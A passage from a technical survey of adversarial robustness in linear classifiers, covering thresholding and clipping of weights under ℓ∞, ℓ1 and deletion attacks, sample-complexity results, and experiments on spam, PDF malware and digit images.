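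The same thresholding explains why more training data can make an adversarially trained classifier worse on unperturbed data, as Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) show in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*. They use the linear loss with a limit on the largest weight, and measure the expected linear loss, not the error rate. If every shift is at most ε, this expected loss eventually rises with each added example.

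The expected weight on a single feature, as a share of the maximum, shows why when μ = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 1.2.

| Examples n | 1 | 4 | 25 | 100 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected weight | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

The feature is useful on unperturbed data, but a classifier that must withstand ε = 1.2 should ignore it. When there are few training examples, the estimate often exceeds 1.2 by chance, and the classifier keeps the feature. Training drops it more reliably as the number of examples grows.

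The theorem of Min and colleagues also describes a middle range, with ε just below the shifts, in which the loss falls, then rises, then falls again. But with the exact minimizer of their stated objective, the expected loss only falls, because when a shift μ is above ε, each added example makes the estimate more likely to exceed ε and less likely to fall below −ε. The loss does rise at one stage if a feature whose estimate is smaller than ε gets a full weight of the opposite sign, but a weight of zero gives a better value of the objective.

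### How many examples robustness needs

Schmidt and colleagues compare how many examples are needed for low standard error and for low robust error. Their main setting is the equal-noise Gaussian model, with ‖μ‖₂ = √d and σ at most a constant times d^(1/4). The typical shift is then 1, which is small compared with the noise when d is large.

A single training example is enough for a standard error of at most 1%, with high probability. The classifier simply uses w = yx. For robust error, they average yx over n examples and prove that at most 1% robust error is possible with

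- one example, if ε is at most ¼d^(−1/4);
- a constant times ε²√d examples, if ε is between that value and ¼.

The table shows typical errors for the averaged weights in a case with 10,000 features, shifts of 1, noise of 6 and an attack of ε = 0.25.

| Examples n | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 72% |
| 2 | 0.007% | 31% |
| 4 | below 0.001% | 2.6% |
| 10 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

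With one training example, only 56.6% of the weights have the correct sign. Because there are 10,000 weights, this small majority is enough to classify ordinary inputs, but an attacker gains from every weight, including those with the wrong sign. The average margin is 0.21 times ‖w‖₁, so an attack budget of 0.25 reverses it. Soft-thresholding at 0.25 would hardly help, since the estimates have a standard deviation of 6.

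Estimation error makes the weights less even here. The best weights are all equal and have an N_eff of 10,000, but after training on one example N_eff is about 6,400. Whether estimation error spreads or concentrates the weight therefore depends on what the best weights are.

Changing the learning algorithm does not remove the need for more data. Schmidt and colleagues draw each true shift at random from a standard Gaussian and set σ to a constant times d^(1/4). They prove that if n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, every learning algorithm, linear or not, has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2. The upper and lower bounds on n differ by a factor of order log d.

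Their proof considers what anyone could know about the shifts after seeing the training data:

1. Given the n examples, the best guess for each shift is the estimate μ̂_i multiplied by n/(n + σ²). If n is small, the guesses are close to zero even though the true shifts are not.
2. The remaining uncertainty about each shift is symmetric around the guess.
3. If every guess is at most ε in size, the attacker can move each feature against the label by exactly that guess. To anyone who has only the training data, the two classes then look the same.
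4. Every classifier trained on those data is therefore wrong half the time on average.

With d = 10,000 and σ = 6, guesses of the shifts from one training example have a standard deviation of 0.16, and the largest is typically about 0.65. An attacker with ε = 0.8 can almost always cancel all of them, so no algorithm has an expected robust error below 49%. If the defender knew the true shifts, the robust error at ε = 0.8 would be practically zero.

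Lack of data thus has the same effect as small shifts. A feature's true shift may be well above ε, but the defender cannot use the feature robustly while the data only support an estimate below ε. The proof uses the same attack for every input of a class and every learning algorithm, so the attack transfers from one trained classifier to another.

Dobriban and colleagues give a more general guarantee that doesn't assume Gaussian data. With high probability, the robust error on the training set is within δ of the true robust error for all linear classifiers at once, provided the number of examples n is large compared with d/δ². The guarantee requires many more than √d examples, but it covers data with no strong signal.

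The data requirement can also apply only to linear classifiers. In a second model of Schmidt and colleagues, every feature is either +1 or −1 and points towards the label with probability ½ + τ, so the mean shift is 2τ. When τ is of order d^(−1/4), one example is again enough for low standard error, but a linear classifier needs on the order of ε²d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, for low robust error. It cannot achieve low robust error when ε exceeds 3τ.

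A slightly nonlinear classifier avoids both problems. It can replace each attacked feature with its sign, which restores the original value of +1 or −1 for any ε below 1, and then apply weights learned from a single example. The mean shifts are small, but the two possible values of each feature are 2 apart, and only a nonlinear classifier can use that gap. The Gaussian model has no such gap.

### Data that a linear classifier can separate

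When there are more features than examples, some linear classifier usually gets every training example right. The logistic loss then has no minimum. Scaling up a w that separates the training data always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without bound during training and only their direction can converge.

The same happens in adversarial training if some classifier gets every attacked training example right. Gradient descent then approaches the direction of the smallest weights, in Euclidean norm, that keep every margin at 1 or more under attack (Li, Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2020, *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*).

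A training set with one example shows how this limit depends on ε. If that example has label +1 and features (3, 2, 1), the limiting weights are proportional to the features soft-thresholded at ε.

| Budget ε | Limiting direction | N_eff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 2, 1) | 2.6 |
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 1.8 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 3 or more | no classifier withstands the attack | – |

The largest budget that any linear classifier can withstand on the whole training set is the maximum ℓ1 margin, which is the largest value over w of the smallest training margin divided by ‖w‖₁. In the example it is 3, attained by the weights (1, 0, 0). As ε approaches this maximum from below, fewer weight directions classify every training point correctly under attack, so adversarial training must approach a maximum ℓ1 margin classifier. When ε is small, the trained classifier stays close to the ordinary support vector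 machine, which maximizes the margin divided by ‖w‖₂.

A vanishing ℓ1 penalty outside the loss leads to a different classifier than a vanishing ℓ∞ attack does. On any separable data set, as the penalty's coefficient λ goes to zero, the weights grow until the smallest margin dominates the loss, and their direction approaches the one that maximizes the ℓ1 margin.

*AdaBoost and robust one-bit compressed sensing* (Chinot, Kuchelmeister and colleagues, 2022) studies AdaBoost, a boosting algorithm that builds a classifier by adding weight to one feature at a time. With a small learning rate and enough steps, AdaBoost also approaches the maximum ℓ1 margin. Maximizing this margin is equivalent to finding the vector w with the smallest ‖w‖₁ that keeps every training margin at 1 or more. This is a linear program with n constraints, one for each training example, so it always has a solution with at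 most n nonzero weights, even if there are a million features.

Having few nonzero weights doesn't guarantee that they are on the right features. Chinot and colleagues prove that the error is small if the true classifier has an effective number of features of at most s, where s is small compared with n. Their features are independent with mean zero, and the labels are the signs of the true classifier's scores, except for m mislabeled examples that an adversary may choose. For Gaussian features, the error is at most of order

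((s + m) log^c(d)/n)^(1/3),

where c is a constant. The number of features enters only through its logarithm. With dense true weights and a fixed rate of noise in the labels, the outcome can be much worse. They note that the error of the maximum ℓ1 margin classifier is then close to one half when d is large compared with n. The ℓ1 geometry thus helps when the right answer is concentrated and gives no such guarantee when it isn't.

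### Alternating between attack and refit

For neural networks there is no formula for the worst perturbation, so adversarial training alternates between attacking the training examples using the current model and updating the model on the attacked examples. If we apply this loop to a linear classifier and refit it completely each time, the classifier may never converge.

We again use the data with one shift of 1 and a hundred shifts of 0.2, with σ = 1 and ε = 0.3. We train with the linear loss and limit ‖w‖₂, so each refit makes the weights proportional to the shifts in the attacked data.

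1. Standard training gives weights proportional to 1 and 0.2, all positive.
2. The attack moves every feature down by 0.3, which turns the shifts into 0.7 and −0.1. The refit therefore gives the hundred features negative weights.
3. The attacker now gains by moving those hundred features up, which turns their shifts into 0.5. The refit gives them large positive weights.
4. The next attack moves them down again, and the weights alternate between −0.1 and 0.5 forever.

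The hundred weights never reach zero, their correct value. At 0.5, the classifier has a standard error of 1.7% and a robust error of 81%. At −0.1, it misclassifies 86% of ordinary inputs and almost all attacked ones. The lowest achievable robust error is 24.2%, which comes from using the large-shift feature alone. N_eff is 101 in one state and 77 in the other, so stopping the loop at any point would again give the false impression that robust training spreads the weight.

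In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues prove that this happens more generally. They use the hinge loss with a Euclidean penalty and assume that features are independent within each class and have opposite averages in the two classes. If a feature's shift is at most ε and its weight is positive after one refit, the weight is zero or negative after the next. They also show that if the penalty is strong enough, the weights don't converge on data with one strong feature and enough small-shift features.

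The trouble comes from treating each attack as fixed during the refit. Balcan and colleagues model this as a game between an attacker and a defender. The game has a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing only their own choice, and the defender's equilibrium weights are unique. In equilibrium, the attacker moves each small-shift feature just far enough to bring its average to zero, so the defender has no reason to give it any weight. Once the feature has zero weight, the attacker gains nothing by moving it further.

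Minimizing the loss with ε‖w‖₁ inside it also gives these features zero weight. In an experiment on 10,000 synthetic examples, Balcan and colleagues found that the alternating method's weights kept fluctuating. The resulting classifier labeled every ordinary test example correctly but none of the attacked ones. Minimizing the loss directly gave much more stable weights.

In practice, each update is usually a small gradient step rather than a complete refit. For a linear classifier, these steps amount to ordinary gradient descent on the convex adversarial loss. The weights of small-shift features may still change sign from step to step, but they move only by about the size of a step, and they settle if the steps shrink.

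### When features and examples grow together

Other researchers study the limit in which d and n both go to infinity at a fixed ratio. Estimation error persists in this limit, whereas it would vanish if the number of features stayed fixed as the data grew. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) analyzes linear classifiers in this limit. The inputs come from a single Gaussian distribution, and a true linear classifier with weights w* determines the labels.

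Vilucchio and colleagues have to shrink the ℓ∞ budget in proportion to 1/d to get errors strictly between 0 and 100%. They also give each feature a standard deviation of 1/√d, so the budget shrinks as 1/√d relative to a feature's own variation. This choice makes sense only for weights spread over a constant fraction of the features. For such weights, the effect of an attack relative to the spread of the score grows with √N_eff, and therefore with √d, and the smaller budget cancels that growth. They remark that sparse classifiers can behave differently.

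The robust-error formula credited to Tanner and colleagues (2025) shows how the weights are spread. For training against Euclidean perturbations, the weights enter the formula as Gaussian draws with variance τ. N_eff is then about 0.64d, as it is for any weight vector that points in a random direction. More data changes τ and how closely the weights align with w*, but not N_eff.

For an ℓ∞ attack, Vilucchio and colleagues suggest penalizing ‖w‖₁, the dual norm. Their argument concerns what they call consistent attacks. Such an attack leaves the score of the true classifier unchanged, so the correct answer stays the same. An attacker under this restriction can lower the margin only by ε times the smallest value of

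‖w − νw*‖₁

over all numbers ν. This is the part of the weights that no rescaling of w* can explain. Training can reduce it by bringing w closer to w*, or by keeping ‖w‖₁ small, since ‖w‖₁ is an upper limit on it.

The benefit of more data depends on the true weights. If they come from a continuous distribution and are spread over all features, the error of even the best possible estimator falls only in proportion to d/n and never reaches zero in this limit. If the true weights are sparse or can take only a few discrete values, a learner may recover them without error once n/d exceeds a critical value.

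In the earlier example with useless features, the true classifier uses only one feature, so a consistent attacker has to leave that feature alone but can move all the others. After training on 100 examples with σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the useless features have more than 99% of the total absolute weight, and the consistent attacker can do almost as much damage as an unrestricted one. At ε = 0.3, the useless features have about half of the weight, so the consistent attacker can do about half as much damage as the unrestricted one.

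## Attacks against which even weights are the right defence

The advice to spread weight evenly comes from work on spam filters and malware detectors, where attackers usually change a few features by a lot. Against such an attacker, the best weights in the Gaussian model are more even than the standard ones, and they become exactly equal if the attack is strong enough.

### Where the advice came from

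In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) warned against giving too much weight to any single feature, because sensors can fail and a feature's distribution can change after training. The usual remedy was a penalty that spreads the weight, but they considered this too generic. They instead built classifiers that withstand the worst possible deletion of features, and tested them on spam and handwritten digits.

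Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, applied the idea of even weights to classifiers under attack. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple Classifier Systems under Attack*, repeated the argument that training data can make a feature look more or less important than it will be once attackers adapt. They tested whether it helps to use bagging, which trains many classifiers on random resamples of the data and combines them.

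This early work argues that even weights force the attacker to alter many features, which helps only if altering each feature takes the attacker some effort.

### The best weights under an ℓ1 attack

The simplest model of an attacker who pays for each change limits the sum of the absolute changes to a total budget B. This is an ℓ1 attack. The attacker does best to spend all of B on a feature with the largest absolute weight, which lowers the margin by B‖w‖∞. With equally noisy features, the robust error is

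Φ(−(w·μ − B‖w‖∞)/(σ‖w‖₂)).

The attack term now depends only on the largest weight, so a defender can weaken the attack by lowering that one weight. The best weights are the mean shifts clipped at a common ceiling c:

w_i = sign(μ_i) · min(|μ_i|, c).

The ceiling is the level at which the parts cut off add up to B. The proof resembles the one for soft-thresholding:

1. Let z_i be the part of μ_i that lies above the ceiling, with the same sign as μ_i. The absolute values of these parts sum to B, so w·z is at most B‖w‖∞ for any weights w.
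2. The mean margin under attack, w·μ − B‖w‖∞, is therefore at most w·(μ − z).
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖w‖₂‖μ − z‖₂.
4. The weights w = μ − z reach this bound. Every feature with a nonzero z_i has a weight of size c, the largest there is, so w·z equals B‖w‖∞.

Soft-thresholding discards the first ε of every shift and keeps the rest, whereas clipping keeps everything up to c and discards the excess. Clipping therefore never removes a feature that has a nonzero shift. As B increases, c falls and N_eff rises or stays the same.

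The next table uses the data with one shift of 1, a hundred shifts of 0.2 and σ = 1.

| Total budget B | Ceiling c | N_eff | Robust error, best weights | Robust error, standard weights | Robust error, large-shift feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 88 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 97 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 27.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 101 | 2.2% | 3.0% | 42.1% |
| 5 | 0.16 | 101 | 5.6% | 50% | above 99.99% |

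At B = 0.8, the ceiling has fallen to 0.2 and all 101 weights are equal. They stay equal until B reaches 21, the sum of all the shifts. Beyond that, no linear classifier has a robust error below 50%. On the same data, an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.2 leaves weight only on the large-shift feature, which gives the worst classifier in the table.

Even weights are a good defence here only because every feature has a useful shift. A feature with no shift would get no weight at any budget, because it would add noise without adding to the margin.

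If the noise differs between features, the ceiling applies to the standard weights μ_i/σ_i² instead of the shifts. In the earlier data with one low-noise feature and a hundred noisy ones, the standard weights are 500 and 0.25. An ℓ1 budget of 0.2 makes all 101 weights equal, because the attacker can cancel the low-noise feature's shift of 0.2. The robust error is then 1.3% for the standard classifier and below 0.001% with equal weights.

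A Euclidean attack falls between the other two. When every feature is equally noisy, it shrinks all the shifts by the same proportion, so the best weights stay proportional to μ.

| Attack | Fall in the margin | Best weights, equal noise | N_eff in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.2 | ε‖w‖₁ | soft-thresholded shifts | 1 |
| Euclidean, any budget below ‖μ‖₂ | B‖w‖₂ | the shifts themselves | 88 |
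| ℓ1, B = 0.8 | B‖w‖∞ | clipped shifts | 101 |

These calculations let the attacker alter both classes, but spammers alter only spam. The defender can then move the threshold halfway towards the shifted class, which leaves both classes with the margin they would have if an attacker with half the budget altered both. The best weights are still clipped shifts, but they now become equal only when B reaches 1.6. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* reports that a linear classifier can become much more secure if its designer chooses a penalty to suit the attack and weighs the two kinds of error differently.

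### How many features the attacker can change

Many spam filters use features that are 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent. An attacker can change such a feature by at most 1, and so cannot concentrate a large perturbation on a single word.

Suppose an attacker may change up to k features, each by at most a. The largest possible drop in the margin is then a times the sum of the k largest absolute weights. This equals a‖w‖∞ when k = 1, as for an ℓ1 attack with ε = a, and a‖w‖₁ when k = d, as for an ℓ∞ attack with ε = a. Increasing k therefore moves from the ℓ1 case to the ℓ∞ case.

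To find the best weights, we again reduce the shifts to make their remaining Euclidean length as small as possible. We can reduce each shift by at most a, and all of them together by at most ka. With a = 0.2 on the same data, we reduce the large shift by 0.2 and divide the remaining 0.2(k − 1) equally among the hundred small shifts.

| Features the attacker can change | Large weight divided by small weight | N_eff | Robust error |
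|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 88 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 4 | 93 | 1.6% |
| 21 | 5 | 88 | 3.7% |
| 50 | 7.8 | 72 | 9.7% |
| 90 | 36 | 13 | 20.3% |
| 101 | small shifts unused | 1 | 21.2% |

Every row with an attack has the same limit on each change. The best weights are more even than the standard ones if the attacker can change fewer than 21 features, and less even if the attacker can change more than 21. So whether to spread or concentrate the weight can depend on how many features the attacker can change, even when the data and the size of each change are the same.

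### Deleted and corrupted features

Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, study an adversary who deletes features by setting them to zero. Their setting also covers features that are missing by accident. For example, a medical diagnosis system might have every test result for the patients in its training data but only some for a new patient.

Deleting feature i removes w_ix_i from the score, but it can't turn the feature into evidence for the wrong class, as an ℓ∞ attack can for every feature whose shift is below ε. Small-shift features are therefore much safer to use under deletion than under an ℓ∞ attack, and they provide backup evidence when the adversary deletes stronger features.

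Dekel and Shamir give each feature a value that expresses its importance. For each input, the adversary can delete any set of features whose values add up to at most N, and knows the classifier when choosing them. Training tries to satisfy two requirements:

- After any allowed deletion, the margin from the surviving features should be at least their total value divided by P, where P is the smallest total value that can survive.
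- No weight may exceed a fixed limit C in size.

The loss is the average shortfall from the required margin. That margin grows with the surviving value, so it is larger when the adversary deletes less.

Checking each possible deletion separately is impractical. With 57 features of value 1, there are about 36 million ways to delete six, and each training example would need a constraint for each. Dekel and Shamir instead use a linear program whose size is proportional to the number of examples times the number of features. It is exact if every feature value is 0 or 1, and otherwise an approximation with a proven error limit. They also give a faster method based on the Perceptron, an algorithm that corrects the weights after each mistake. Their version moves any weight outside the range from −C to C to the nearest end of the range, and averages the weights over all steps.

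In *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, a longer version of the work, Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009) explain why they limit the largest weight. A penalty on ‖w‖₂ lets a classifier put a large weight on one feature and compensate with small weights elsewhere, and a penalty on ‖w‖₁ goes further and sets some weights to zero. Both penalties make the classifier more dependent on features that the adversary might delete.

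A small experiment illustrates the danger, using 1,000 examples with 20 features that a linear classifier could separate perfectly. Each label was then flipped with probability 0.2, and two exact copies of the final label were added as features, each assigned a value of 10. With one copy deleted, a standard support vector machine and the new method both made no errors. With both deleted, the support vector machine was wrong on 47.7% of test examples and the new method, trained with N = 20, on 22%. Without either copy, the flipped labels make an error of about 20% unavoidable.

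A classifier with a perfect feature can fit its training data without learning anything from the other twenty features. Training against deletion forces it to learn from them too. This benefit is different from averaging out noise, because without deletion the two copies alone would be enough.

Dekel and colleagues compared their methods with a support vector machine and an improved version of Globerson and Roweis's method on four data sets. The adversary greedily chose the most useful features of each test example and either deleted them or replaced them with random noise.

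| Data | Features | Compared with the support vector machine | Compared with the Globerson–Roweis method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumors | 10 | better for deletion, about equal for noise | about equal |
| Spam | 57 | better | about equal |
| USPS digits | 256 | better | better |
| MNIST digits | 784 | better | better |

They attribute the larger gains on digits to redundancy among neighboring pixels, which carry much of the same information. A classifier gains little from even weights when few of its features are redundant.

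The digit results also depend on how much of the adversary's budget each deletion uses. Dekel and colleagues set each feature's value according to how much information it carries about the label on its own, so deleting an important pixel uses more of the budget. When they gave all MNIST pixels the same value, the adversary defeated every method, including theirs, even with a small N. They argue that more reliable sensors could protect the important pixels in practice. Even so, the digit results show robustness to an adversary that can delete fewer pixels when it targets informative ones.

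Units are also a problem for the limit on the largest weight. If we record a feature in units ten times smaller, its values become ten times larger and the same classifier needs a weight ten times smaller. Deleting the feature does as much damage as before, but the limit C now restricts its weight less. Equal limits on the weights make sense only if the features have comparable scales.

Dekel and Shamir show that when there are many redundant features, replacing some with random noise does little more harm than deleting them, even though the noise can push the score in the wrong direction. Suppose the adversary corrupts a fixed share of n features. The useful part of the score, which comes from the untouched features, grows in proportion to n, while the noise from the corrupted features grows only as √n if it is independent. With enough features, the useful part is larger even when the adversary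 corrupts most of them.

### Spam, PDF files and digits

Demontis and colleagues tested how much the choice of penalty matters in practice. They start from the equivalence of Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, under which an ℓ1 attack calls for a penalty on ‖w‖∞, a Euclidean attack for one on ‖w‖₂, and an ℓ∞ attack for one on ‖w‖₁. Their argument for even weights under an ℓ1 attack therefore also counts against even weights under an ℓ∞ attack.

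They trained five support vector machines that differ only in the penalty.

| Classifier | Penalty | Typical weights |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | ‖w‖₂² | few exact zeros |
| Infinity-norm | ‖w‖∞ | many equal to the maximum |
| 1-norm | ‖w‖₁ | many zeros |
| Elastic-net | mixture of ‖w‖₁ and ‖w‖₂² | some zeros |
| Octagonal | mixture of ‖w‖₁ and ‖w‖∞ | some zeros, the rest more even |

Demontis and colleagues proposed the octagonal penalty because zero weights save memory and computing time, which matters on small devices. In the Gaussian model, the penalty also corresponds to an attacker who can change every feature by up to ε and has an additional ℓ1 budget of B. The best weights against this attacker come from soft-thresholding the shifts at ε and then clipping what remains, so features with shifts of at most ε get zero weight and the largest weights become equal.

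The spam data came from a public collection of about 75,000 emails. Demontis and colleagues used 200 features, each recording whether a particular word was present. The malware data consisted of about 5,500 harmless and 6,000 malicious PDF files. Its 114 features count keywords in each file's structure. From each data set they drew 500 harmless and 500 malicious examples, used half for training and half for testing, and repeated this five times. The simulated attacker knew the classifier completely and altered only malicious test examples.

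The infinity-norm classifier lost accuracy most slowly on both data sets as the attacker changed more features. The octagonal classifier was reasonably secure and had many more zero weights. Demontis and colleagues conclude that the infinity-norm classifier can be far more secure than the standard one against attacks that change few features.

The experiment's design partly favored this outcome. The researchers chose the strength of each penalty by maximizing a sum of accuracy, sparsity and evenness, with accuracy weighted most heavily, so they rewarded evenness before testing whether it helped. The comparison still supports the theory, because all five classifiers went through the same selection and the one that the theory predicts would do best did.

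For digits, they modified an image of a 9 until a classifier labelled it an 8. Sparse attacks left obvious specks, while dense ones left a slight blur. The infinity-norm and octagonal classifiers held up better against the sparse attack, and the standard and elastic-net classifiers held up better against the dense one. This also agrees with the theory, but the evidence is a single image. The dense attack was Euclidean, so none of these experiments tested even weights against an ℓ∞ attack.

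### Why evenness is a poor measure of security

Demontis and colleagues measure evenness as

E = ‖w‖₁/(d‖w‖∞),

which is 1 if all weights have the same size and 1/d if only one is nonzero. An older formula, which Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, trace to the early work on even weights, sorts the weights by size and adds up the share of the total held by the largest one, the largest two and so on. After rescaling, it gives 1 for equal weights and 0 for a single nonzero weight. It equals one minus a rescaled Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality. For the weights (2, −1, 2) and (10, 1, 1) it gives 0.8 and 0.25.

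Zhang and colleagues tested whether the evenness of a classifier's weights predicts its security. They trained 200 linear spam classifiers on 200 emails each and measured how many words, on average, an attacker had to change to get a spam email past each one. The correlation between this number and evenness was almost zero. They call the result surprising and suggest that evenness fails as a predictor because it is calculated from the weights without using the data.

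The Gaussian model supports this explanation. An ℓ1 attacker needs an average budget of w·μ/‖w‖∞ to bring the margin to zero. If every weight has the same sign as its shift, this equals

d · E · m,

where m is the weighted average shift. Evenness is only one of the three factors. A classifier can have very even weights and still be easy to evade if it puts them on features with small shifts.

Adding useless features makes the problem obvious. In the data with one shift of 1 and a hundred of 0.2, an attacker facing equal weights must change the features by a total of 21 on average. Now add 10,000 features with no shift. If the classifier ignores them, E is 0.01. If it gives them the same weight as the others, E rises to 1, but the attacker still needs the same total change on average, and the extra noise raises the standard error from 1.8% to 42%.

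Evenness also doesn't account for the direction in which an attacker can change a feature. In the PDF experiment, the octagonal classifier had a lower E than the standard one but was more secure. Demontis and colleagues explain that their simulated attacker could only increase the keyword counts, because removing content might break the file. Such an attacker can lower the score only through features with negative weights, so large positive weights do no harm. For example, the weights (5, −1, −1) have E = 0.47, while (2, −2, 2) have E = 1. If the features have equal, independent noise, the attacker can lower the first classifier's score by two-thirds as much as the second's, relative to the noise in each score.

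Zhang and colleagues therefore measure security directly, by simulating the attack, and use the result to choose which features to include in a classifier. Starting with none, their method repeatedly adds the feature that gives the best combination of accuracy and average number of changes needed for evasion. On spam data with 500 candidate words, the resulting classifiers detected significantly more altered spam than classifiers with features chosen for accuracy alone. Without an attack, the difference in detection was not statistically significant. The method is slow because it has to simulate attacks on every candidate classifier.

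On PDF files, where the attacker could again only add keywords, the method mainly chose features with higher values in malicious files. An attacker can't lower those values to make the file look harmless. Zhang and colleagues used a nonlinear classifier here, but the reason for preferring such features is the same as in the linear example.

### When a strong feature can move

An attacker who can shift an image or rotate it slightly may move a strong feature to a different pixel. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) combines this with an ℓ∞ attack in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. The attacker can first swap the strong feature x₁ with the feature at any of N positions, including its own, and then change every feature by up to ε = 2η, which is enough to reverse all the small shifts.

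Rowe and colleagues argue that if any linear classifier beats chance here, the best one has equal weights on the N reachable positions and zero weights everywhere else:

1. A position that x₁ cannot reach always holds a small-shift feature, which the ℓ∞ attack turns against the label. The best weight there is zero.
2. If a reachable position had zero weight, the attacker would move x₁ to it. The classifier would then see only reversed features and do worse than chance.
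3. If the weights on the reachable positions differed, the attacker would move x₁ to the smallest of them. Lowering the other weights to the same size would keep the contribution of x₁ and reduce the influence of the reversed features.

So an ℓ∞ attacker's ability to move one feature can force a classifier to spread its weight. This spreading adds noise and reversed features to the score, whereas in the earlier examples it averaged out noise. It is worthwhile here only because the value of x₁ under attack can't be predicted.

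We can calculate the loss of accuracy for the earlier example, with d = 10,000, η = 0.03, ε = 0.06 and an x₁ that matches the label 95% of the time. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time against the ℓ∞ attack alone. A classifier with equal weights on all the features is right 99.9% of the time against the swap alone, because moving x₁ doesn't change its output. The next table shows the accuracy under both attacks of a classifier with equal weights on the reachable positions, for an x₁ that can move up to a given number of pixels horizontally and vertically.

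| Largest move in pixels | Reachable positions N | Accuracy under both attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95% |
| 1 | 9 | 58.4% |
| 2 | 25 | 51.0% |
| 3 | 49 | 46.6% |

A one-pixel shift removes most of the classifier's advantage over guessing. The classifier can't withstand both the ℓ∞ attack and the swap, because withstanding the first requires all of its weight on x₁ and withstanding the second requires even weights.

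Rowe and colleagues state a theorem that no linear classifier beats chance if N = d/8, η is at least 1/√d and d is at least 24. The last step of their proof has a sign error, and correcting it raises the minimum d to 47. At d = 24, with η = 1/√24 and an x₁ that is always right, equal weights on the three reachable positions still achieve 55% accuracy. For large d, N = d/8 is far more movement than the attacker needs. When x₁ is right, the mean score under attack is proportional to 1 − (N + 1)η, which is zero or negative once N + 1 reaches 1/η. In the example with d = 10,000, this happens at N = 33, whereas d/8 is 1,250.

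Neural networks can do better than the theorem allows for linear classifiers, but combined ℓ∞ and spatial attacks are hard for them too. Rowe and colleagues tested a network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. It classified 53.0% of images correctly under an ℓ∞ attack and 3.5% when the attacker could also rotate and shift the image. Another network, trained by alternating at random between ℓ∞, spatial and combined attacks, reached 35.3% under the combined attack.

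## What has been measured on image classifiers

In the Gaussian model with independent noise, training against ℓ∞ attacks gives zero weight to every pixel whose mean shift is below ε. Researchers can check this directly on handwritten digits, where a linear classifier works well and has one weight per pixel. For photographs, they use neural networks and measure how strongly the output depends on each pixel of a given image.

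### Pixel weights in linear classifiers

The earliest results come from MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression misclassified 1.6% of ordinary 3s and 7s and 99% of attacked ones. Because the model had no adversarial training, these error rates show how badly standard weights can fail, but not what robust weights look like.

They considered ε = 0.25 a fair test because nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, and people can still read the digits after a change that large. The attack is severe for a linear classifier, because a pixel with values between 0 and 1 has a mean shift of at most 0.5. A budget of 0.25 therefore rules out every pixel whose average brightness differs between the classes by less than half the full range.

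Goodfellow and colleagues trained a small neural network adversarially. Its error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its weights became visibly more localized. Their attack takes one step along the sign of the gradient, which is the worst perturbation for logistic regression but not necessarily for a network, so the network's error under the worst perturbation may be higher than 17.9%.

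An ordinary ℓ1 penalty on the first layer did not work as a substitute. A coefficient of 0.0025 was too large and kept the training error above 5%, while smaller coefficients brought no benefit. Although 0.0025 is a hundred times smaller than ε, in logistic regression the threshold of a penalty with this coefficient reaches 0.25, the value of ε, once the average probability given to the wrong label has fallen to 1%.

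Tsipras and colleagues proved a theorem about the conflict between standard and robust accuracy, and also tested the threshold on real images. They trained linear classifiers to distinguish 5s from 7s, with and without an ℓ∞ attack of ε = 0.2, and plotted each pixel's weight against its correlation with the label. They define this correlation as the absolute value of the mean of yx_i, which equals the mean shift when the classes are equally common.

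The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels with almost no correlation, while the robust classifier gave none to pixels whose correlation was below a threshold that depended on ε. This is the most direct evidence for the thresholding rule. It also shows that the rule can work well when neighboring pixels share noise, although in theory a pixel with no shift can be useful in that case.

The accuracies they report are less reliable.

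| Training | Accuracy, training images | Accuracy, test images | Attacked accuracy, training images | Attacked accuracy, test images | ‖w‖₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.38% | 92.10% | 13.69% | 14.95% | 41.08 |
| Adversarial | 94.05% | 70.05% | 76.05% | 74.65% | 13.69 |

The robust classifier's accuracy on test images cannot be higher with an attack than without one, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged. The number 13.69 is also given for two unrelated quantities, which may be a copying error. The large gain in accuracy under attack is probably real, since it appears on both sets of images. The fall in ‖w‖₁ would be little evidence about concentration even if the figure were right, because shrinking all the weights equally would also lower ‖w‖₁.

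Tsipras and colleagues then trained ordinary classifiers on only the most correlated pixels. Adding less correlated pixels raised the standard accuracy and lowered the robust accuracy. With few enough pixels, an ordinary classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training could have reached the same weights, so it evidently did not find the most robust linear classifier. It minimizes a loss rather than the error rate, and they stopped it after 100 passes through the data. Still, the result suggests that much of the benefit comes from leaving out small-shift pixels.

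Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, work out how single training steps produce this pattern. For a linear classifier, a step on an attacked example changes weight i in proportion to

yx_i − ε · sign(w_i).

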